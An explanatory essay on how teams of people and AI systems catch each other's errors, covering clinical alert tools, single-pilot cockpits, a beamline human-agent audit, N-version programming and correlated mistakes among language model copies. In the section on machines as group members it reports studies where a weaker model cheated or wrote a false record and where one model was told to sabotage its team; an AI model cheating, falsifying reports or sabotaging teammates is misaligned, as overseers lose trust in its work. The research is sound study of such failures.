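Experts in the randomised trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in 28.4% of cases. This figure would be higher if clinicians were mainly filtering out bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so these results are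 probably closer to what a clinic would see if it installed the software and did nothing more to encourage its use.

The benefit of a warning depends heavily on what people leave out when they follow only part of it. Suppose the tool flags 90% of serious errors. Clinicians would stop about 69% of serious errors (0.9 × 0.768) if following the advice partly is enough to prevent the harm, but about 18% (0.9 × 0.195) if they must follow it fully.

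Designers can do better than ranking alerts by how likely they are to be right. An interruption is worthwhile if

*p* × *a* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *a* is the chance that the person acts on it, *h* is the harm this would prevent, and *c* is the cost of interrupting, including the attention it takes away from later alerts. A warning about an unnecessary antibiotic might be right half the time and prevent one unit of harm. A warning about an infant's heart might be right only one time in 20 but prevent 100 units. If people are equally likely to act on both, the second is worth ten times as much, although it is nearly always a false alarm. A tool that hid its least reliable warnings would hide that one.

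### Why a cockpit still has two pilots

In MASAI, software took over most of the second reader's work. Some manufacturers and airlines want automation to do something similar on long flights, so that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined this idea and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. EASA was concerned about losing the second pilot's cross-check, and also that the lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill and that the resting pilot might be groggy if woken in an emergency.

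Automation can check some things more reliably than a second pilot does. On the ordinary flights that Berman observed, the other pilot corrected only about 11% of deviations. A computer could, for example, compare the weight on the speed card with the weight on the fuel panel before every landing.

But most of those deviations did no harm, so the 11% tells us little about how often a second pilot prevents a crash. Automation also checks best when somebody has worked out in advance what could go wrong. A second pilot can recognise that a colleague is confused, work out an unfamiliar problem and fly the aircraft. An alarm can do its job perfectly and still leave a lone pilot with the wrong idea of what it means. On the Helios flight, the pressure warning sounded and two pilots misunderstood it. (This also shows that a second pilot is no guarantee.)

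The two cases also differ in what happens when the software fails. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and a day's delay in reading one would rarely matter. A pilot flying alone may have a few seconds to respond and no one to consult.

Equal safety is also harder to prove in aviation than in cancer screening. A trial with 106,000 women could show that AI support was unlikely to leave many more interval cancers, because there were 175 of them to count. Fatal airline accidents are much rarer. If flights with two pilots had one fatal accident in every five million, an airline trying the new arrangement would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. (After *n* flights without an accident, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.) Regulators therefore have to judge such a change largely from simulators, fatigue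 research and analysis of how things could go wrong. EASA concluded that equal safety has not been demonstrated in today's cockpits, but it did not find that equal safety is impossible.

### A scientist and five agents at an X-ray beamline

In an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a scientist and a team of AI agents checked each other's work, whereas in a clinic or a screening programme the checking goes only one way. The scientist used the agents to study films of tiny particles with a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and plotted and reported the results.

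Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message from three sessions and traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. They found 392 corrections. In each session, between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, though often those participants were all agents.

This table adds up the three sessions, leaving out 36 errors that the audit could not trace to a message.

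| Error introduced by | Errors caught | Caught by whoever made it | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by another specialist agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |

(For the first two rows, the last column covers any specialist agent.)

Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. These were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder, giving a value off by a factor of ten, or saying that the team had collected no data when the files were already on the disk. In one case the scientist gave the nominal distance from the sample to the detector, and the analysis agent used calibration data to show that it was inaccurate. The agents could catch these errors because they could read the files and calculate the right answer.

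The scientist caught 3 of the specialist agents' 24 errors in one session (12%), 8 of 64 in another (12%) and 15 of 57 in the third (26%). These shares are small, but the scientist tended to catch errors that required scientific judgment or a look at the results. For example, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure, and that the software had fitted orientations to data without a valid peak.

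In the clearest example, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw from a plot that the measured positions still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm between points. The specialist agent that chose the positions then found the fault in its program and corrected it.

The lead agent had checked the number in the configuration, while the scientist had looked at where the instrument actually measured. Seifert and Hutchins's evaluator did the same kind of check when he compared the navigation team's answer with the physical world. The scientist needed only a plot and a clear idea of what it should look like, and didn't have to know how the program worked or even be able to read it. This kind of overlap seems much easier for people to keep than the ability to do an agent's whole job.

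A conventional experiment of this kind needs three experts, in acquisition, analysis and optimisation. With the agents, one scientist could run it. This saves a lot of labour, but it also removes two people who might have noticed something odd in the same plot.

The audit counts only errors that somebody caught, which was also a problem with the ships. If the specialist agents had made another 57 errors in the third session that nobody noticed, the scientist would have caught about 13% of their errors instead of 26%. The audit also doesn't grade errors by severity. Between 32% and 41% of corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement and required no fix, so many of the errors were probably minor.

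Language models also did most of the labelling. Luthra's team had two models from another company recheck the corrections, and they confirmed 84% and 79% of them. A human annotator agreed with 18 of the 21 they checked. Among the corrections that both models confirmed, 58–70% involved several participants, almost the same range as among all corrections. The labels therefore seem accurate enough to show the broad pattern. But the results come from one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, and a less experienced scientist might not have known that the positions looked wrong. There was also no session without the scientist for comparison. All the agents ran mainly on the same model, so they might miss the same things.

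### Machines as members of a group

Agents at the beamline could easily correct the scientist, who presumably wanted to know if the data folder was wrong. Colleagues aren't always so receptive, and the last step requires a checker to raise a problem even when someone is pressing it not to.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models in small teams where one teammate followed a script. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure would reflect its teamwork. Five leading models resisted a teammate who pushed for an unsafe shortcut in 93% to 98% of tests, and always reported a falsified or hidden result. These models seem to do much better than first officers and junior nurses do with their seniors, though the tests are not directly comparable.

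The same models did less well when the danger was less explicit. In one set of tests, a senior teammate became absorbed in a minor fault as the main deadline approached, a situation familiar from airline accidents. The leading models refocused the team in 67% to 94% of tests. In another set, an important task was assigned to nobody, and the models stepped in without being asked 54% to 87% of the time. Models that took over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record scored between 64% and 98%.

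A machine that refuses an obviously dangerous order may therefore still let a colleague gradually get into trouble. Wu and colleagues used scripted lines and other language models as teammates, so their results don't show how people would respond to being interrupted by a machine, such as whether an irritated captain would dismiss its warning.

The order in which people and machines give their answers may also matter. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI, which was right on 13 of the puzzles. Some students worked alone with the AI, and the others worked in groups of four. Some groups discussed each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first.

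| | Correct before AI advice | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 68% |
| One person with the AI | – | 69% |
| Group that saw the AI's answer first | 58% | 79% |
| Group that discussed the puzzle first | 50% | 75% |

(The "before" figures combine the members' individual answers, before any discussion.)

The groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and those that talked first were the least likely. This fits the idea that colleagues can protect each other from a machine's mistakes. Skitka found the opposite with pairs in a flight simulator. The results may differ because the students here had no other task and had to agree on an answer aloud. But there were only a few groups, and their advantage over the AI alone was not statistically significant.

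The groups that talked first also relied less on the AI when it was right. Natali's team suggests that they may have become attached to their own answer. They also had only one minute to reconsider it, while the other groups had two minutes to discuss the AI's answer. If an AI checks people's answer only after they have decided, that answer is independent of the AI, but they may be reluctant to change it.

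Penda's designers ran into this problem with real patients. They first considered having AI Consult check the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and found it uncomfortable to take it back. So the designers moved the checks to when the clinician finished typing each part of the record. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda also had to persuade them to type during the visit.

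## When members of a team make the same mistake

A timely check by someone who looks carefully and speaks up can still fail if the checker would have made the same mistake. Suppose two officers both learned that a certain buoy marks the safe side of a channel, when it marks the dangerous side. If one sets a course on the dangerous side, the other will approve it. Their errors are correlated, meaning that both officers make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

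Shared mistakes are a particular worry when team members have overlapping knowledge. People who learn a job from the same instructors may learn the same mistakes, and copies of one language model have learned everything from the same data. Two very similar team members may understand each other's work well but have little to add to it.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose one checker misses a fraction *m*₁ of errors and another misses *m*₂. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is *m*₁*m*₂. If their misses are correlated, it is:

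P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If we count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The second term is the covariance, the amount by which joint misses exceed what we would expect by chance.

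If each checker misses 20% of errors, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Both miss the error | Second checker misses it, if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The last column matters for the chain of probabilities, in which a colleague has to understand an error to catch it. If the errors people make are the ones their colleagues also find hard to recognise, testing colleagues on a random sample of errors would overestimate the probability that they understand the errors made in practice.

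The formula also shows that a less accurate person can be the better second checker. If the first checker misses 20% of errors, an outsider who independently misses 40% leaves 8% uncaught (0.2 × 0.4). A colleague who also misses 20% leaves fewer uncaught only if *ρ* is below 0.25. The better choice therefore depends on *ρ*, which hardly any organisation has measured.

Correlation between two checkers' mistakes increases their joint misses by the largest factor when each checker rarely makes mistakes. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both miss one error in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both miss about 11 in 10,000. A hospital would need a very large sample to detect such a weak correlation, even though it makes joint misses about 11 times as common.

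### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to use programs to check each other. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer, so three versions still give the right answer if only one is wrong. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that cost was a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started to experiment with multiple versions again.

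Multi-version programming works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

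Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test only about 126 times.

Even a low correlation between the failures of any two programs could produce this. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 tests and one from Irvine failed on 936, so by chance they should have failed together on about two. They failed together on 325, roughly 150 times as many, yet the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22.

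The students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Faults shared by several programs appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of these mistakes, so experience did not guarantee a different perspective.

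About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch the unusual mistakes first, leaving mostly common ones. If the same thing happens in human teams, a high interception rate could be misleading. Suppose a team makes 900 errors that only one member would make and 100 that any member would make, and it catches 99% of the first kind and 20% of the second. It catches 91% of errors overall, but 80 of the 89 that get through are mistakes the whole team shares. Adding another member with the same training would do almost nothing to reduce those 80.

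The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson stress that their result may not extend to other programs and that N-version programming can still be useful, though it is less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately.

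A more important limit is that the experiment counted failures without grading them by severity. Each program produced 241 results per test, of which only the decision to launch was a true output. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong. We therefore know that the programs failed together far too often, but not how often two of them would have launched a missile by mistake.

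They also mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. This is a sensible design because a difference stops the trains instead of leaving somebody to work out which program is right. But if both programs have the same fault, their results match, and the signal can stay green.

### Talking until everyone agrees

The students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Hutchins's computer simulations suggest that talking can also lead people who start out with different views to make the same mistake.

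Hutchins was interested in how a group settles on an interpretation, such as whether a light ahead is a buoy or a fishing boat. *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction*, an excerpt from *Cognition in the Wild* reposted on a blog in 2020, gives nuclear plant operators, flight crews and bridge teams as examples of small groups that must maintain a shared interpretation of a situation. The situation may be too complex for any one member to take in all the information.

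Hutchins represented each person by a small network of linked units. Units that fit the same interpretation support each other, and units that conflict suppress each other, so a network tends to settle into one consistent interpretation. Each network also receives evidence from outside. He then connected the networks into a community and varied how strongly each one influenced the others, which he called persuasiveness.

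*The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), another excerpt on the same blog, reports that as persuasiveness increased, the networks moved in groups, and faster, towards one of the available interpretations. Once there, they responded only a little to further evidence. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a view by discounting evidence against it. Hutchins concluded that a group with very rich communication could be more prone to it than any individual.

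Without communication, each network still had a confirmation bias, but different networks could get stuck on different interpretations. A network's interpretation depended on its internal links, the evidence it received, and its starting state. In a human team, these correspond roughly to what people know, what they can see, and what they expect. Varying any of the three across networks produced a range of interpretations, as long as communication was not too rich.

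The simulations show that this can happen, but not how often. Hutchins asked whether communication among real people could ever be rich enough to produce such a bias, and answered only "perhaps". He mentioned one experiment with people, by Buckhout in 1982, in which witnesses to a crime described the suspect first individually and then as a group. The group descriptions were more complete but also contained significantly more incorrect details, some of them stereotypes.

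This seems to contradict what Seifert and Hutchins found on the ships, where open communication exposed errors. The findings fit together better if we separate evidence from conclusions. A recorder who repeats a bearing aloud gives colleagues a number they can check against other information, but colleagues who hear an officer conclude that the ship is well clear of the rocks may stop looking. The nurses who asked a colleague to confirm a dose they had already worked out were also sharing a conclusion. A team could reasonably share readings freely but ask people to hold back their interpretations until everyone has formed one. Hutchins's simulations didn't test this rule, though, and it would be dangerous to delay a warning when the rocks are close.

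### Accurate models that are wrong together

Language models are unusually well suited to studying correlated errors because researchers can ask several copies the same question and compare their mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) did this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints.

In their version, each player follows one of two hidden conventions. For some players, a hint about a card's colour means "play this card" and a hint about its number means "keep it". For others, the meanings are reversed. A player who misreads a teammate's convention may therefore cause the teammate to throw away a valuable card.

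The researchers gave language models the record of the first two rounds of 250 games and asked them to work out each player's convention. Each of the four players has three teammates who need to read him correctly, and the researchers represented these teammates with three separate answers from the same model. If only one teammate reads him correctly, that teammate can often still save his important cards.

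The table covers players who had received at least one hint, which gave the models some evidence about their convention:

| Model | One observer is right | All three are wrong | All three would be wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
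| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

A single observer's error rate fell from 32% with the weakest model to 11% with the strongest, Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were therefore barely better than one. If the copies' errors had been independent, the chance that all three were wrong would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

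A better model mostly avoids the mistakes that only some of its copies would make, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that every copy makes. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three copies in the sample also did so 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Testing may similarly have left the students' programs with the faults they shared.

Most of the correlation between the models' errors arose because some players were harder to read than others. A statistical model that accounted only for this difficulty and each model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 4 to 11 times the rate expected if errors were independent. But the three most accurate models shared more errors than difficulty could explain, with an excess of 66% for Opus 5.5.

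Mixing models made shared mistakes less common. When each observer was a different Claude model, all three were wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5. The mixed team did better even though its members were individually less accurate, averaging 82.6%. Its advantage was modest because its members still had trouble reading the same players.

At its highest thinking setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) but was no more accurate on players who had received a hint. Its three copies were worth 1.10 independent observers instead of 1.11.

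Beaumaster and Schrater cite Kim and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models both get an ordinary test question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. They also cite Jo and colleagues (2026), who point out that some agreement on errors is expected because questions differ in difficulty, and that the amount that looks excessive depends on how researchers allow for difficulty.

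The Hanabi study usefully links shared errors to their consequences, but it used a game and one style of prompt, and the observers never discussed their answers. The researchers registered many of their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Of 73 predictions, 48 held, three held in part, 21 failed and one was not scored.

### When a shared mistake does less harm

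Correlated errors are not always bad, but they make a team less safe when one correct check is enough to prevent harm. Suppose two pharmacists check the same prescriptions, each makes a mistake on 20% of them, and a patient is safe as long as one pharmacist is right. The pharmacists fail 4% of patients if their errors are independent and 20% if they make exactly the same errors.

Now suppose that each pharmacist prepares one of two drugs, and the treatment fails if either drug is wrong. It fails for 36% of patients if the pharmacists' errors are independent, but for only 20% if their errors are fully shared. The pharmacists make 40 mistakes for every 100 patients in both cases, but those mistakes affect 20 patients when errors are shared and 36 when they are independent.

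Beaumaster and Schrater prove more generally that shared errors hurt when a second error does more additional damage than the first, as it does when each person is the other's backup, and help when it does less because the first has already spoiled the result. Correlated errors are therefore usually harmful in a team that relies on its members to catch each other's mistakes.

In Hanabi, teammates mostly served as backups for one another. In simulated teams with at least two lives (the number of fatal mistakes a team can make before it loses), planting the same wrong belief in every observer removed 17% to 35% of the benefit the team could have gained from reading its members correctly. The teams also lost 28% to 36% more of their critical cards. With only one life, a single misreading could end the game, so the researchers expected shared errors to help overall. Shared errors did not help,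 apparently because their benefits and harms cancelled out.

In a second task, a coordinator assigned 12 workers to jobs without knowing the rule that determined which jobs suited each one. Some programs for guessing these rules were right only about half the time. Acting on their guesses still beat doing nothing in 33 of the 35 combinations of program and penalty that the researchers tried, although a manager who required high accuracy would have rejected all of these programs. Fewer than 0.4% of the programs' errors did serious damage.

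The researchers therefore suggest deciding whether to use a system by adding up the harm from each possible error multiplied by its probability, the extra harm from each pair of errors multiplied by the probability that both happen (the joint-miss probability from the formula above), and the benefit when everything is right. They find the harms by planting errors in a simulation. On data from the language models, this method approved no clearly harmful uses in 20 random splits of the data, while a rule based on accuracy approved about three in each split.

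They had developed the method on the same models, which makes its results look better. But it also did well on other programs, making one clearly harmful approval across 20 splits, while the accuracy rule made such approvals in 17 of them. The method would be difficult to use elsewhere. A hospital, for example, has no simulator in which it can plant a wrong belief about a patient and watch what happens. It would also have to think of the serious errors in advance, as it would if it planted errors to test its reviewers.

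### What exactly do they share?

The mistakes above had different causes, and a team can address some of them while keeping its overlapping knowledge. Members share knowledge if they know how to do the same job. They share information if they rely on the same evidence or messages in a particular case. They share an origin if the same process produced them, as with copies of one model. Two ship's officers from different navies, for example, might both know how to plot a position but have learned different habits and use different instruments.

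Beaumaster and Schrater compared shared knowledge with shared information among people, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which asked thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. The project trained some forecasters, chosen at random, and put some into teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. The researchers used data on 6,608 forecasters and 497 questions with known answers to estimate how often to expect two people to both be wrong, given the question's difficulty and each person's accuracy.

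Forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than forecasters with different training (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.006). Pairs on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs on different teams (1.11 to 1.20), and groups of three 1.21 times as often (1.11 to 1.41). For example, if two forecasters on different teams were both wrong on 20% of questions, two on the same team would both be wrong on about 23%.

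This is encouraging for overlapping knowledge because it suggests that people can learn the same method without making the same mistakes, and that letting them see each other's answers is the bigger risk. But the project may not have assigned people to teams at random. Teammates could have been similar from the start or read the same newspapers, so the link between being on a team and sharing errors is only an association. The training result is stronger because the project assigned training at random. Still, a forecasting course is much less training than a career in one profession, and it might leave most of a person's old assumptions unchanged.

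The correlation between teammates also doesn't mean that teams made forecasters worse, because seeing a colleague's forecast could correct many mistakes and still make the remaining ones more alike. That could be a good trade for someone who wants the best single forecast, but it would be a poor one for someone relying on the second forecaster to catch the first one's errors.

None of these three kinds of sharing explains errors caused by hard cases. In one research dataset, three people labelling the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, even though they were not a team and had nothing to discuss. Presumably a few blurry photographs misled nearly everyone. Adding reviewers, whatever their backgrounds, won't help much with a blurry photograph, but another photograph might. On the ships, a depth reading provided a separate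 check on the bearings, since an error at the alidade has no effect on the depth of the water.

Distinguishing these causes also helps a team choose a second checker. If both checkers might make the same mistake because they share information, the second should use a different instrument, or at least form a view before seeing the first answer. If the risk comes from shared training, the team needs someone trained elsewhere or a different model. In either case, the second checker can know as much about the job as the first.

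### Teams that overrule the member who is right

Even if team members make different mistakes, the team still has to follow the member who is right. Hidden-profile experiments show that groups of people often fail to use what only one of them knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of language models do any better.

In one study, teams of four models with no assigned roles discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one model in the team received the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking. That model did well alone, but the team's ranking had 56% more error than the expert's. Telling the team which model was the expert didn't help, as its ranking then had 59% more error than the expert's.

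A possible reason, judging from the transcripts, is that the other models tended to propose something between their own rankings and the expert's instead of accepting the expert's. In two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse. Compromise can be useless for catching errors, even though it is a natural way to settle a disagreement about a price. For example, if one ship's officer wants to pass north of a rock and three want to pass south of it, a course between the two would hit the rock.

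These ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small models and are now old. The study also tested teams that included stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
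| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

In the main result, teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. The comparison is with the last column, a perfect team that always picks a member with the right answer. Compared with the best single model, teams did about equally well on three benchmarks, slightly worse on GPQA Diamond and much worse on MATH-500. When the researchers told the teams which member had the most expertise on each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This is better than the paper's title suggests, although nobody in a real team could supply that hint so reliably.

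The gap between the first and last columns shows that the models made different mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, at least one team member had the right answer to almost half the questions, while the best single model answered 29% correctly. The teams had the variety that a second checker is supposed to provide, but they lost most of it in discussion.

In the ranking tasks, larger teams did worse relative to their expert, presumably because there were more members to compromise with. But when the researchers told one member to sabotage the team, performance barely suffered, because compromise diluted that member's bad advice as well as the expert's good advice. A team can't always tell whether a lone dissenter is right, so one that simply became more willing to follow dissenters would also be easier to mislead.

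Teams can use evidence to tell the two apart. Pappu's team cites research in which human groups matched their best member when they knew who it was and when that member could demonstrate the answer. The quartermaster who corrected the novice's turning point could demonstrate the answer, since anyone could check that the ship would not be back by 1600. An experienced nurse who has only a feeling that something is wrong with a patient will find it much harder to persuade three colleagues who point to normal test results.

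### One AI system advising many people

People and AI systems should make fairly different mistakes, since they learn in different ways and often have different information. In the beamline audit, the agents and the scientist did tend to catch different kinds of error. But a more accurate system isn't always a better backup. The newer breast-screening software, for example, did better only on cancers that radiologists had found without it.

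People who would otherwise make different mistakes from a machine can also start making the same ones once they see its answer. In Skitka's flight simulator, students working without an automated aid caught nearly every event that the aid failed to announce, but students who had the aid often missed these events, even when they worked in pairs.

An invented example shows how this could happen while everyone's work improves. Two doctors each misdiagnose 20% of cases, independently, so both get the same case wrong 4% of the time. Their hospital gives them an AI system that is right 95% of the time. When the AI is right, each doctor errs 10% of the time, and when it is wrong, each errs 80% of the time.

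| | One doctor is wrong | Both doctors are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 20% | 4% |
| Both use the same AI system | 13.5% | 4.15% |
| Each uses a different AI system, with independent errors | 13.5% | 1.8% |

When both doctors use the same system, each makes about a third fewer mistakes (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 13.5%), but the pair is no safer than before (0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 4.15%). A hospital that measured only the individual doctors would call the system a success, and might even decide that they no longer need a second opinion. If the doctors used two different systems, the pair would be wrong less than half as often. The last row is optimistic, however, because different models also make some of the same mistakes.

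In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with real people. Seventeen participants watched simulated drone footage and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. An AI assistant coloured the sight red or blue to show its own judgment, which was sometimes wrong. One version of the assistant gave faster but less accurate advice than the other. The researchers then combined the participants' answers to simulate teams of up to eight.

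| When the AI assistant was wrong | One person is right | Team of eight is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fast advice | 50.2% | 74.1% |
| Slow advice | 61.1% | 100% |

When the assistant was right, teams of eight were right at least 99% of the time with either version. Baker's team thinks that people followed the fast advice before they had looked properly, and so all made the same mistake, while slow advice gave them time to form their own view. This is plausible, and it fits the idea of asking people to judge first.

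But the experiment doesn't show that correlated errors explain the whole difference. People who saw the fast advice were also less accurate individually, and a simple majority of people who are right half the time is no better than one person, even if their errors are independent. Independence doesn't easily explain the perfect score either, because a majority vote among seven independent people who are each right 61% of the time would be right only about 73% of the time. The teams weighted answers according to how quickly people responded, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as speed, and the members of these teams never met.

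When thousands of people use the same model, they can all get the same wrong answer on the same day. Suppose each of 100 hospitals treats one patient a year with a rare combination of drugs, and its model makes a dangerous recommendation in one such case in 100. If every hospital used a different model and the errors were independent, about one patient a year would receive a dangerous recommendation. If they all used the same model, there would be a 1% chance in any year that all 100 patients received one. The average is the same, but a shared model can produce a disaster that no hospital would recognise, because each would see only its own patient.

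Sharing a model still has an advantage, because a fault that appears in 100 hospitals gives 100 teams a chance to notice it. Once somebody reports it, the supplier can correct it everywhere. This only works if the hospitals tell each other about errors that seemed isolated, and if at least some of them check the model against another source.
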